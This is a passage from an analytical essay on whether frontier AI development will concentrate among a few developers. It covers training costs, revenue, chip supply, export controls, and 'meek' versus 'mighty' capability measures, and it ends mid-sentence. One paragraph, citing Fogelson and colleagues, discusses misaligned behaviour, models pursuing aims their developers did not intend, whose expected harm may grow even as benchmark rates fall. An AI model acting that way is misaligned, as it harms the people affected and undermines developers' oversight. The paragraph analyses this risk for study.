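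Prediction has a harder limit in chaotic systems. If small errors in measuring today's conditions double every day, measuring ten times more accurately extends a useful forecast by only 3.3 days, and measuring a thousand times more accurately extends it by ten. Amodei accepts this too, and adds that even an enormous increase in computing power would extend such predictions only a little.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. They consider many existing tests of persuasion too easy, because the subjects only had to state a belief or give up a £20 bonus to charity.

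Both predictions look doubtful. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply posted on LessWrong, says they have already been proven false or soon will be, and compares Narayanan and Kapoor's essay to earlier doubts about computer chess. Narayanan and Kapoor had anticipated this comparison. They think machines win at chess mainly because speed matters so much in the game, and that few real tasks depend on speed to the same degree.

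Their essay also accepts that AI capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but it distinguishes capability from power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. It argues that people with AI tools gain power as the tools improve, so there is no useful sense in which AI would be more intelligent than people using it.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor argue in 2026

More recent statements put less weight on irreducible error. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor et al. (2025) expect AI to reach top scores on existing benchmarks by about 2028 but to keep failing at some routine real-world tasks until at least 2029, because of rare and unusual errors. If rare errors keep AI out of hospitals or power stations, a slightly more reliable model could be worth a great deal, which would count against the idea of flat returns.

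In their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan based their May 2026 argument about jobs on the speed of adoption. They argued that companies have to build products, reorganise work and deal with regulation before a new capability has much economic effect. They also accepted that evidence was mounting that AI agents could work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

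Slow adoption delays the value of a better model but does not limit it. The delay could still help smaller developers. The newsletter estimates that rivals, and especially governments, can match frontier capabilities within months, while reorganising a large company may take years. By the time the company is ready to use a new capability, several developers may offer it.

### Whether intelligence itself has a limit

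François Chollet, who designs tests of AI, goes further and suggests that intelligence itself may have a limit. The idea follows from his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which treats intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In posts from March 2026, which the economics writer Noah Smith reproduces in his newsletter Noahpinion, Chollet describes intelligence as "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compares improving it to making a ball rounder, which matters little once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere.

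A guessing game shows how such a bound works. The best way to find a number between one and a million with yes-or-no questions is to halve the range each time, which takes at most 20 questions. No method can guarantee an answer in fewer, so a superintelligence would do no better than a child who knows the halving method.

Chollet concedes that individual humans haven't reached the bound and that machines have other advantages, such as speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall. He thinks people can get most of these from external tools. Alex Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, agrees that intelligence isn't a single quantity like height, but calls Chollet's argument "mostly wrong".

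Mathematics is the clearest evidence that humans can be a long way from the limit. In July 2026 an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for 87 years, and Smith adds that many of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős are now almost trivial for the best models. Mathematicians had computers, libraries and each other throughout that time, but these had not brought them up to the limit. Mathematics avoids two bottlenecks that matter elsewhere, because proofs and counterexamples need no new laboratory data and anyone can check them. The investor Clifford Sosin, whom Smith quotes, thinks that coding and most administrative work resemble mathematics in this respect, but that most of what matters in the world consists of complex systems that reasoning alone cannot work out.

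Smith thinks Chollet could be right about individual ability and still wrong about the effects of AI. Unlike human experts, models can be copied. AI could also record the thousands of small tricks that employees use without noticing, such as those behind the German company Zeiss's extremely smooth mirrors, and so help weaker firms catch up. And it may find patterns too complicated for any person to grasp or explain. If Smith is right that most of these gains come from copying, speed and memory, many developers could supply them without having the world's most intelligent model.

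### A market of cheap specialists

If returns are flat in many tasks, customers have good reason to buy the cheapest model that does each one well. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) draw partly on this idea to propose that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may first appear as a "patchwork" of many narrower agents that pass work to each other. They define AGI as a system able to do any task that humans routinely do.

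Their example is a financial report. One agent takes the request and asks a second to search for market news and company filings. A third extracts the revenue and income figures, a fourth writes code to analyse the trends, and the first assembles the results. None of them could produce the report alone. Shared protocols for communication between agents, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, make it easier to find and combine specialists. If connecting them remains difficult, the network will stay sparse.

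Tomašev and colleagues argue that a frontier model costs too much to be worth using for most tasks. Suppose a specialist model costs 1 cent per task and succeeds 95 per cent of the time, while the frontier model costs 20 cents and succeeds 99 per cent of the time. The extra 19 cents reduces the chance of failure by four percentage points, so the frontier model is worth buying only if a failure costs more than $4.75 (0.19/0.04). A routing program could send the few tasks with such costly failures to the frontier model and the rest to specialists. Developers who can't afford a frontier training run could then survive by selling models that do one thing cheaply.

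Falling prices both help and threaten this arrangement. If the frontier model's price drops to 2 cents, the model becomes the better choice whenever a failure costs more than 25 cents, which is true of far more tasks. Tomašev and colleagues reply that specialised models may still be slightly cheaper. But a slight saving might not justify the work of finding, testing and connecting dozens of specialised models when one general model would do.

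A patchwork of many agents also doesn't have to involve many developers. According to the paper, the agents may be copies of a single base model, in which case one company could supply the whole network and cut it off. Whoever runs the routing program would also have a strong position, since that program determines which specialist agents get work.

### Why a small advantage can still win the market

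The main objection to all these arguments is that even if there is a limit on what society gains from better AI, a slightly better seller can still take most of the customers. Kording and Marinescu's equation doesn't include AI companies, and they note that it doesn't account for a lack of competition among AI providers.

In their simple case, suppose a manufacturer's output is worth $100 million a year when P and I are both 1, and two developers offer models with I = 100 and I = 110. The better model raises output from $198.02 million to $198.20 million, or less than 0.1 per cent. Economists would call returns almost flat, yet the manufacturer gains about $178,000 a year from the better model and will choose it if the price difference is smaller than that. With 10,000 such customers, the leader could earn up to $1.8 billion a year more than its rival, eighteen times what GPT-4 reportedly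 cost to train. Unlike a slightly better restaurant, which fills up and turns people away, a developer with a slightly better model can serve everyone if it has enough chips.

The rival's best response is to cut its price. It can keep the business if its model is cheaper to run by more than $178,000 a year per customer. In this example, a 10 per cent lead becomes less valuable as both models improve. When the choice was between I = 10 and I = 11, the better model was worth about $1.5 million a year to the same manufacturer. If the leader's training budget keeps rising, it would eventually spend more on staying 10 per cent ahead than its customers would pay for the difference.

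The premium need not shrink in contests such as trading and lawsuits, where customers pay to beat an opponent.

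## The case that a few developers will stay ahead

A company with a slightly better model than its rivals can invest its earnings in building an even better one. People who expect a few developers to stay ahead think that only a handful of companies can afford to keep doing this, and that governments will make it harder for others to join them. The cost of staying near the front may keep most competitors out even if no single developer leaves the rest behind.

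### One training bill, many customers

A developer has to pay for training before it has any customers. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) explains how this shapes the market. Pre-training, which creates a general model, costs the same however many people use the model. Fine-tuning, which adapts the model to a field such as medicine, adds a smaller fixed cost for each field. Running the model costs comparatively little per request.

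Training a $1 billion model costs $10 per user if 100 million people use it and $1,000 per user if one million do. If the model stays competitive for a year and each user costs another $20 to serve, the developer with 100 million users breaks even at $30 per user and the developer with one million at $1,020. The smaller developer could train a cheaper model, but it would no longer be at the frontier. The same model can also correct essays, plan holidays and find errors in programs, so a large developer can spread the training cost over many industries as well as many people.

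A simple formula shows how many developers a market can support. Let S be what customers spend each year, m the share of that money left after running costs, and F what each developer must spend each year to stay at the frontier. If the developers share the market equally, their number n can't exceed

n = mS/F

If S is $100 billion, m is one half and F is $10 billion, the market has room for five developers. Korinek and Vipra argue that fast growth in F is pushing the industry towards natural monopoly, a market that one supplier can serve more cheaply than several. They add that S is growing too, and that nobody knows whether S or F will grow faster.

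Those who expect more competition point to prices. When Korinek and Vipra wrote in November 2024, many observers thought leading developers were barely covering their running costs. Economists call this Bertrand competition, in which sellers of near-identical products undercut each other until the price equals the cost of serving one more customer. The products were similar enough that users comparing answers from the two top-ranked models preferred the leader's only about 55 per cent of the time.

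But at such prices no developer recovers the cost of training. Korinek and Vipra compare the situation with the early years of digital platforms, when many companies lost money for years before a shake-out left only one or a few. They think developers had already begun to expect this in 2024, when Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI alongside a $650 million licensing deal, and Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.ai. Low prices show that the leaders had little power over their customers in 2024, but it's still possible that only a few developers will survive.

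Customers can also switch. A ChatGPT user gains little from other people using ChatGPT, whereas someone who leaves a social network loses contact with friends. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI's share of American companies' spending on AI fell from 50 to 27 per cent while Anthropic's rose to 40 per cent. The two still had 67 per cent between them, so many customers had simply chosen a different leader. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900 per cent, which means that customers from a year earlier now spend roughly nine times as much with the company. They may be spending more with its competitors too, but they don't seem to be leaving.

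A better reply is that some developers don't need to recover their costs by selling models. Meta could give its Llama models away because it earns its money from advertising. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading AI firms at about a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined. Some of that revenue comes indirectly, through cloud computing and advertising. If these firms had to cover all their costs by selling frontier models, it would be hard to explain why there are six of them.

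### The rising price of entry

In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated the cost of the final training run for 41 models that ranked among the top ten in training compute when they were released. They counted the energy used and the value that the chips lost during the run. This cost grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. For GPT-4 it was $40 million, not counting salaries and earlier experiments. If the trend continued, a training run for such a model would cost $1 billion by the start of 2027.

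A newcomer has to pay for much more than a training run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, twenty times their estimate for the training run. An established company can use the same hardware to train its next model or serve customers. A newcomer has to buy or rent the hardware before it has anything to sell. It also has to hire people away from the leaders, who can offer researchers high salaries and plenty of chips.

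The leaders' spending has kept rising. Josh You calculates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's compute spending has been tripling each year, and Epoch AI reports that the company has committed to about $50 billion for 2026. These totals include the chips that serve customers, so they overstate what a single model costs to train. According to Epoch AI, training accounted for about $4.1 billion of Anthropic's $9.7 billion in costs in 2025.

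Much of the money pays for data centres, and a typical one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion up front. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reports that Anthropic has agreed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years for up to five gigawatts of Amazon's capacity. Amazon is investing $5 billion in Anthropic, with an option to add up to $20 billion. A deal like this makes a developer less independent, because its supplier is also a shareholder and may sell models of its own.

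Newcomers do sometimes raise the money. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and 17 months later its Grok-2 model was among the top three in the rankings that Korinek and Vipra used. They take this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough can enter, but Musk was already one of the richest people in the world. Lenders will also fund growth in advance. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes nearly $50 billion of debt raised for Anthropic's expansion, much of it before the company's revenue jumped. Anthropic already had a leading model, however. Neither case suggests that an ordinary start-up could do the same.

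More developers will probably train models that are large by today's standards. On recent trends, Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030, though a single developer may account for several of the 200. The efficiency gains that widen access in this way, known as the access effect, also help the leaders move ahead.

So far, revenue has kept up with spending, which is what matters for the formula above. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue grew from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, a rate of 7.5-fold a year. If F grows three- or fourfold a year while S grows 7.5-fold, the market has room for more frontier developers each year.

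The economist John Sutton gave a reason to doubt this conclusion in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). When companies can improve quality by spending money in advance, and buyers care about quality, a bigger market makes it worthwhile to spend more. F then rises with S, and the number of companies may hardly change. AI seems to fit this description well, because developers can use scaling laws to predict fairly well what they will gain from extra spending.

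### What Anthropic's accounts show

The detailed accounts Anthropic published in late 2026, while preparing to go public, complicate the idea that size brings easy profits. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports revenue of $17 billion for the three months to September and an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter.

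However, the loss isn't good evidence that competitors are weakening Anthropic. The company blamed it mainly on $5.0 billion of computing bought on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than long-term ones, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Without those charges it would have made about $1.4 billion. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million, or roughly 3.5 per cent of the total, between the second and third quarters. Competition was having some effect on prices, but a shortage of cheap chips contributed much more to the loss.

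That shortage explains why Anthropic has signed such large contracts. Its commitments total $895.4 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, puts OpenAI's at $750 billion. Few other companies could commit a similar amount, and when the leaders reserve chips and electricity years ahead, less is left for everyone else.

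The same contracts could also bring a leader down. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* that about $448 billion of the commitments fall due before the end of 2030, an average of about $105 billion a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year, and much of it comes from customers without long-term contracts, who can leave while Anthropic still has to pay for the chips. If followers' models became good enough for most customers, a developer with few fixed obligations could cut its prices further than Anthropic could afford to.

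### When a small advantage takes most of the reward

In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), the economist Sherwin Rosen explained how someone slightly better than the competition, such as a comedian or musician, can earn many times as much. A recording lets one musician serve millions of listeners at little extra cost, and most listeners don't think two mediocre recordings make up for one excellent one.

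In Rosen's model, a buyer pays a price p for each unit of a service and also gives up something worth s, such as the time it takes to use it. If the quality is z, the full cost per unit of quality is (p + s)/z. Buyers go wherever this is lowest, so every seller who stays in business must offer the same value, v:

(p + s)/z = v, and therefore p = vz − s

Suppose a law firm pays $1 for an AI-written draft and $99 for a lawyer to check it. Another model is 10 per cent better, so ten of its drafts are as useful as eleven of the first model's. If these drafts also take $99 each to check, the firm will pay up to $11 for each one, eleven times the price of the first model's, because its total bill then rises by 10 per cent, to $110, for 10 per cent more value. The weaker model's developer can't win by cutting its price, because even if its drafts were free, the firm would still pay up to $9.90 for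 each of the better ones.

This advantage comes almost entirely from the lawyer's time. If software did the checking for $1, the full cost of a draft from the weaker model would be $2, and the better model could charge only $1.20. As AI takes over the work around a task as well as the task itself, price competition should become more effective.

A small advantage can be worth even more in positional competition, where the reward depends on finishing ahead of somebody else. If one trading program wins 55.3 per cent of its encounters with another, it has a greater than 99.9 per cent chance of winning the majority of 1,000 independent encounters. In 2024, the chance that users would prefer the top-ranked model's answer to the second-ranked model's was also about 55.3 per cent. In cyber conflict, a defender who finds 990 of the 1,000 flaws in a program is still exposed to an attacker who finds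 one of the remaining ten. A small advantage matters less in a lawsuit, because it happens once and the facts may decide it whatever model each side uses.

A developer can profit from such contests without entering them. If it sells its best model to both sides, neither gains an advantage, but a side that stopped paying would risk falling behind. That would send a great deal of money to whoever has the best model. The value of the prize limits this spending, since two companies competing for a $10 million contract won't rationally spend $50 million on AI to win it. Some contestants also won't accept the same supplier as their rivals. A hedge fund wants something its competitors don't have, and an army has good reason to avoid a model that a foreign government can switch off. Rivalry between users could therefore keep several developers in business, perhaps one for each camp.

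### Altman's claim about the value of intelligence

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, writes in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each equal step in intelligence takes about ten times as much as the last. He also thinks the social and economic value of linearly rising intelligence is "super-exponential", meaning it grows faster than any fixed multiple per step. He therefore sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

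The table shows why "super-exponential" matters. Cost and value both start at 1. Each step multiplies value by 4 in the third column, but by 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and then 64 in the last.

| Steps in intelligence | Cost | Value, exponential | Value, super-exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 100 | 16 | 8 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 64 | 64 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 256 | 1,024 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 1,024 | 32,768 |
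| 6 | 1,000,000 | 4,096 | 2,097,152 |

With ordinary exponential growth at this rate, value falls further behind cost with each step, and investors should eventually stop. With super-exponential growth, value is only 6.4 per cent of cost at the third step but overtakes it at the sixth, and every later step is a better investment than the one before. So even if Altman is right about the shape of the curve, an investor also needs to know which step the industry has reached.

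Altman offers no measurements to support the claim. One argument for it is that a modest improvement at each stage of a long job can greatly increase the chance of finishing it, as in the earlier example of ten programs that must all work. Another is that a more capable model can do new kinds of work in addition to the old kinds. Kording and Marinescu's equation gives the opposite result wherever physical work is the bottleneck.

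Revenue provides some indirect evidence. Epoch AI calculates that OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue grew 3.1-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 7.5-fold in the first part of 2026. If Altman's claim is right, steady gains in capability would produce this kind of acceleration. But capability may have accelerated too, and companies that were slow to adopt earlier models may only now be paying for them. The acceleration in revenue may also be over, since Anthropic's revenue grew 144 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 but 47 per cent in the third, which is still a rate of about 4.6-fold a year.

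The bigger problem for the case that a few developers will stay ahead is that AI can create much value for society without earning its developer a matching amount of revenue. Altman himself says that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. The price per token fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. Within a couple of years, most of the value of a capability seems to go to its users. A leader can keep a large share of the value only while it offers something its competitors can't yet.

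### Who has the chips to run the copies

Even if everyone had the same model, those with more chips could do more with it. An actor with a hundredth of the leader's chips can run only a hundredth as many copies at the same speed. Stealing or downloading a model's weights doesn't change this.

AI 2027 is a scenario about very rapid AI progress. Its *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed, using only 6 per cent of its compute. A follower with the same model and a hundredth of the chips could run 10,000 copies if it devoted the same share to them. If it used all its chips, it could run about 167,000, but it would have none left for customers or training a successor.

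The gap matters most when the two sides compete directly, for instance in searching for software flaws or running experiments. It also matters if AI does AI research, where extra copies may speed up development of the next model. It matters much less to a hospital that needs 200 copies to handle its records. The number of copies is therefore a better guide to which developers could overpower others than to how many can stay in business.

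Most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI yet, and followers could in principle rent some of the rest. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and Google DeepMind may have had 1 million to 2.5 million. Followers could also run more agents on the same hardware by using more efficient models. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million frontier agents at once, or billions of agents based on efficient open models.

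However, OpenAI's and Anthropic's share of the total is growing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If one company's compute grew fourfold a year, its share of the world's supply would grow 1.6-fold a year. A company that started with a tenth of the supply would have all of it in about five years. Its growth would have to slow before then, but by that point it could already have a very large share.

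Even fewer companies supply the chips. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from February 2024 that Nvidia controlled 98 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics chips, the main type used for AI, although Google and others have since expanded production of their own designs. Concentration doesn't prove that a supplier can dictate terms. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on AI supply chains, notes that a company may simply have won its customers by being efficient. But a shortage at one dominant supplier is a serious problem for a follower, however that supplier became dominant.

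Having many copies of an AI might also make large organisations more effective. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) starts from economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that central planners fail because local people know things they can't pass on to the planners. For example, a café manager knows the neighbourhood's tastes, so it makes sense for the manager to own the café. AI can turn much of this knowledge into data that a head office can use.

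In their model, λ measures how much more a manager's effort yields when head office directs all the cafés together, and α is the share of that effort's value that a manager could get alone. Once head office can obtain the local knowledge, central ownership is certain to be better if λ > 1 + 3α. If α is 0.2, this condition is met when coordination makes the manager's effort more than 1.6 times as productive. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger companies and more concentrated industries as a result, though they also discuss conditions that would still favour decentralisation. Their prediction is about companies that use AI. The effect on AI developers could go either way, since a few giant customers might all buy from the leading developer or might be rich enough to build their own models.

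### Governments as gatekeepers

Governments can limit who gets chips, who may use a model and who may publish one. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, although it has changed the rules several times. In June 2026 it went further with an order restricting who could use a finished model, which led Anthropic to withdraw two models for a time. Developers need lawyers, security staff and political connections to cope with such rules, and large companies can get these more easily.

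The June order nevertheless affected one of the leaders and gave competitors a chance to win over its customers. It also suggests that counting companies can be misleading. If one government can order several frontier developers to stop serving the rest of the world, those developers are less independent of each other than their separate ownership implies.

China has similar powers. In August 2020 it added certain kinds of AI, including systems that recommend content by analysing users' data, to the list of technologies that companies need a licence to export. Many observers thought the change gave Beijing a say in any sale of the video app TikTok, whose Chinese owner was then under American pressure to sell. Foreign developers can keep building on Chinese models they have already downloaded, but they can't be sure that Beijing will always allow new ones to be released abroad.

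Small developers would lose a cheap starting point if more dangerous capabilities led the US government to restrict open-weight models. Supporters of open release say it encourages competition and gives researchers and small companies something to build on. Opponents worry that criminals or hostile states could misuse a dangerous model that nobody can recall. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not restrict them for now. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged their release, partly because they could become global standards.

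Export controls also give other governments a reason to pay for alternatives. Korinek and Vipra list a Chinese semiconductor fund of $47.5 billion, set up partly in response to the American controls, along with more than $50 billion under the US CHIPS and Science Act and €43 billion under the European Chips Act. Huawei now has an AI data centre in Inner Mongolia that runs on its own Ascend chips, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A government that fears dependence may support a national developer for years even if it never makes a profit, in which case the number of surviving developers would no longer depend on fixed costs.

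But few governments can do this at the frontier. The European programme's entire €43 billion would pay for little more than a single one-gigawatt data centre, while Anthropic's agreement with Amazon alone covers up to five gigawatts. Large states or blocs that fear dependence on foreign developers could plausibly sustain a few of their own. Smaller countries would have to share a developer, accept a model some way behind the frontier, or keep buying from abroad.

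## Whether the gains from capability have a ceiling

Outspending rivals year after year makes sense for a developer only if the extra money keeps buying some benefit. Fogelson and colleagues, the MIT group that extended the meek-models argument, attribute much of the disagreement about whether AI will spread among many developers or concentrate in a few to differences in how people measure that benefit. When the same two models are compared, the follower's may catch up with the leader's on one measure but never on another.

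### Meek and mighty measures

Let P(C) be the performance of a model trained with effective compute C. Fogelson and colleagues require only that P changes smoothly and that extra compute never lowers it, since a developer whose bigger model turned out worse could keep using the old one. The effective compute of a follower with a fixed budget grows by a factor a each year, and the leader's by a larger factor b. Both start at C0. A measure is "meek" if the gap between them vanishes in the long run, whatever the growth rates and the starting point:

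P(b^t · C0) − P(a^t · C0) → 0 as t → ∞

Any other measure that meets the basic requirements is "mighty". Under a mighty measure, the gap can grow forever or settle at a constant size.

The paper proves that every bounded measure is meek. If performance never falls as compute grows and can't pass a ceiling, it has to level off. Both developers' compute grows without limit, so their performance levels off at the same point, though the leader gets there sooner. That point may be below the top of the scale. If no amount of compute takes a model past 93 per cent on some test, both developers finish at 93.

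A measure without a ceiling is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, so that P(C)/log log C shrinks to zero. The original meek-models calculation, in which effective compute grows 3.92-fold a year for the follower and 14-fold for the leader, shows why. With C0 set to 1 for simplicity, the natural logarithm of effective compute rises by 1.37 a year for the follower and 2.64 for the leader, so the gap between the two logarithms widens every year but their ratio stays at 1.93. Taking the logarithm again turns that fixed ratio into a fixed difference of ln 1.93, or about 0.66. The leader's advantage therefore stays constant on a measure that grows like log log C and shrinks toward zero on one that grows more slowly.

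The proof assumes that the measure doesn't alternate endlessly between bursts and plateaus. Fogelson and colleagues also show that the classification holds if compute grows only as a power of time (for example, t³ for the leader and t² for the follower), though the gap then takes longer to close.

Very few real measures are close to the dividing line. To raise log log C by 0.69, a developer has to square its compute, say from 10^13 operations to 10^26. Raising it by the same amount again takes 10^52. It is hard to think of a useful quantity that improves that slowly but never stops improving. In practice, then, a measure is meek if it has a ceiling and mighty otherwise.

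### One pair of models on two measures

The earlier example of ten programs that must all work had a fixed length. Suppose instead that a job can have any number of steps. A model that gets each step right with probability p, makes independent errors and never repairs one completes n steps with probability p^n, so the longest job it can finish with probability s is

n = ln s / ln p

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to argue that small gains in accuracy can be worth far more than they seem. A model that errs on 1 per cent of steps has even odds of completing a job of ln 0.5 / ln 0.99, or about 69, steps. A model that errs on 0.5 per cent is only half a percentage point more accurate, but it can manage about 138 steps at the same odds. When errors are rare, n is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles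 the length of job a model can complete, however low the rate already is. That length therefore has no ceiling, even though accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent.

Fogelson and colleagues assume that errors fall in proportion to the reducible loss, which shrinks with compute C as C^(−α), so halving errors takes 2^(1/α) times the compute. With the Chinchilla exponent of 0.155, that is 87 times, which the paper rounds to 90. The leader can increase its effective compute that much in 1.7 years and the follower in 3.3. With the older exponent of 0.057, halving errors would take about 190,000 times the compute.

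The table applies these rates to two developers whose models both start with a 1 per cent error rate per step.

| Year | Leader's error rate | Follower's error rate | Gap in accuracy (percentage points) | Leader's job length at even odds | Follower's job length at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 0 | 69 steps | 69 steps |
| 5 | 0.13% | 0.35% | 0.22 | 540 steps | 200 steps |
| 10 | 0.017% | 0.12% | 0.10 | 4,100 steps | 580 steps |
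| 20 | 0.0003% | 0.014% | 0.014 | 248,000 steps | 4,800 steps |

The gap in accuracy never exceeds a quarter of a percentage point, but the leader's jobs end up about 50 times as long as the follower's. Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the difference with two software engineers. One checks an agent's code every few hours and wants fewer mistakes in each batch, so will eventually hardly care which model wrote it. The other wants the agent to work alone for as long as possible, so will always prefer the leader's model.

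But a customer with one long job is in the same position as the first engineer. In year 20, a job of 10,000 steps has a 97 per cent chance of success with the leader's model and a 23 per cent chance with the follower's. By year 40 the follower's chance is 98 per cent, so the leader keeps its advantage only with customers whose jobs keep getting longer.

### Nines of reliability

Engineers often describe reliability by counting nines, so 99 per cent is two nines and 99.9 per cent is three. For an error rate ε, the number of nines is log10(1/ε), which has no ceiling. Under the same scaling law, this number rises by only 0.155 for each tenfold increase in compute, so each extra nine takes about 2.8 million times as much compute. The leader gains a nine every 5.6 years and the follower every 10.9, so the gap between their counts widens even as their benchmark scores converge.

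The value of another nine of reliability depends on how much the errors cost. A payment company that handles ten million transactions a day has 1,000 failures at four nines (99.99% success), 100 at five and 10 at six. If each failure costs the same, each nine saves a tenth as much as the one before. Further nines keep their value only if the number of transactions or the damage from each failure keeps growing.

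Fogelson and colleagues apply this reasoning to misaligned behaviour, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. A safety benchmark might record how often a model misbehaves, which can't exceed 100 per cent, but more capable models could do more damage each time. If the frequency falls by 20 per cent a year and the damage per incident rises by 50 per cent, expected harm rises by 20 per cent a year (0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2) even though the benchmark score improves.

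A similar point was central to an earlier dispute over whether large language models acquire certain abilities suddenly as they grow. Some researchers had concluded that they do. According to Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues replied that the apparent jump "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". A test that gives credit only when every part of a long answer is right can make steady improvement on each part look like a sudden jump.

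### Whether real models follow the formula

Sinha and colleagues tested the idea on a deliberately simple task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common words with whole numbers between −99 and 99, then named a word each turn and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best of these, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Larger models lasted longer, with no sign of diminishing gains, although the researchers compared at most four sizes in each model family.

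However, the errors were not independent. They became more common as the job went on, partly because earlier mistakes made the models more likely to make new ones. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the earlier turns, accuracy at turn 100 fell. Models that reason at length before answering did not have this problem and could carry out many more steps. Even a small model can do the arithmetic one step at a time, but the models tested differed widely in how many steps they could carry out in a single turn. GPT-5 managed over 2,100, nearly five times as many as the runner-up, Claude 4 Sonnet, which managed 432.

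More realistic evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and reports their time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. The philosopher Toby Ord at first found that a constant chance of failure per minute fitted METR's data well, as Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, explained. This is the step formula with minutes in place of steps. He changed his mind in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton showed that the failure rate declines as a task goes on. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts a model in which the chance of completing a task of length t is

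exp(−(t/λ)^k)

A constant failure rate corresponds to k = 1, but estimates of k for AI agents cluster around 0.6. At that value, halving the failure rate throughout a task would multiply the time horizon by 2^(1/0.6), or about 3.2, which makes small improvements even more valuable than the step formula implies.

The revision matters most for reliable work. If an AI model has a 50 per cent time horizon of ten hours, a constant failure rate implies that it can do tasks of up to 8.7 minutes with 99 per cent reliability. Hamilton's model cuts that to about 30 seconds, while METR's curve, which fits the data slightly better, gives roughly ten minutes. Ord concludes that nobody knows the horizons at 99 per cent, the level that much useful work needs, and METR doesn't report them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a good estimate would require many more tasks,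 and very short ones. The tasks METR uses are also much "cleaner" than most paid work.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, looked for the link between compute and task length more directly by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the training methods were nearly the same. Over about four orders of magnitude of training compute, the time horizon rose roughly as a power of compute, as it should if the measure is mighty. The rise levelled off somewhat at the top, though less once they allowed for the largest models having too little training data for their size. They inferred many of the horizons from benchmark scores, and they don't regard the result as decisive.

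The scaling law also underestimates the pace of progress. In the calculation above, the leader's job length doubles every 1.7 years. METR's measured time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the recent figure at about 3.6 months. Much of this growth must come from something besides larger pretraining runs, and reinforcement learning is an obvious candidate. If followers can copy the methods, they will share in the gains.

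Compute spent running a model seems to behave differently from compute spent training it. Fogelson and colleagues note that letting a model work longer on a task has so far brought sharply diminishing returns in time horizon, though the measure has no ceiling in principle. A follower that can't afford to run its model for long on a task may therefore lose less than one that can't afford training.

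### Fixed opponents and improving ones

Games show how a skill can be meek and mighty at once. In the Bradley–Terry model of competition, each player has a strength γ, and player i beats player j with probability

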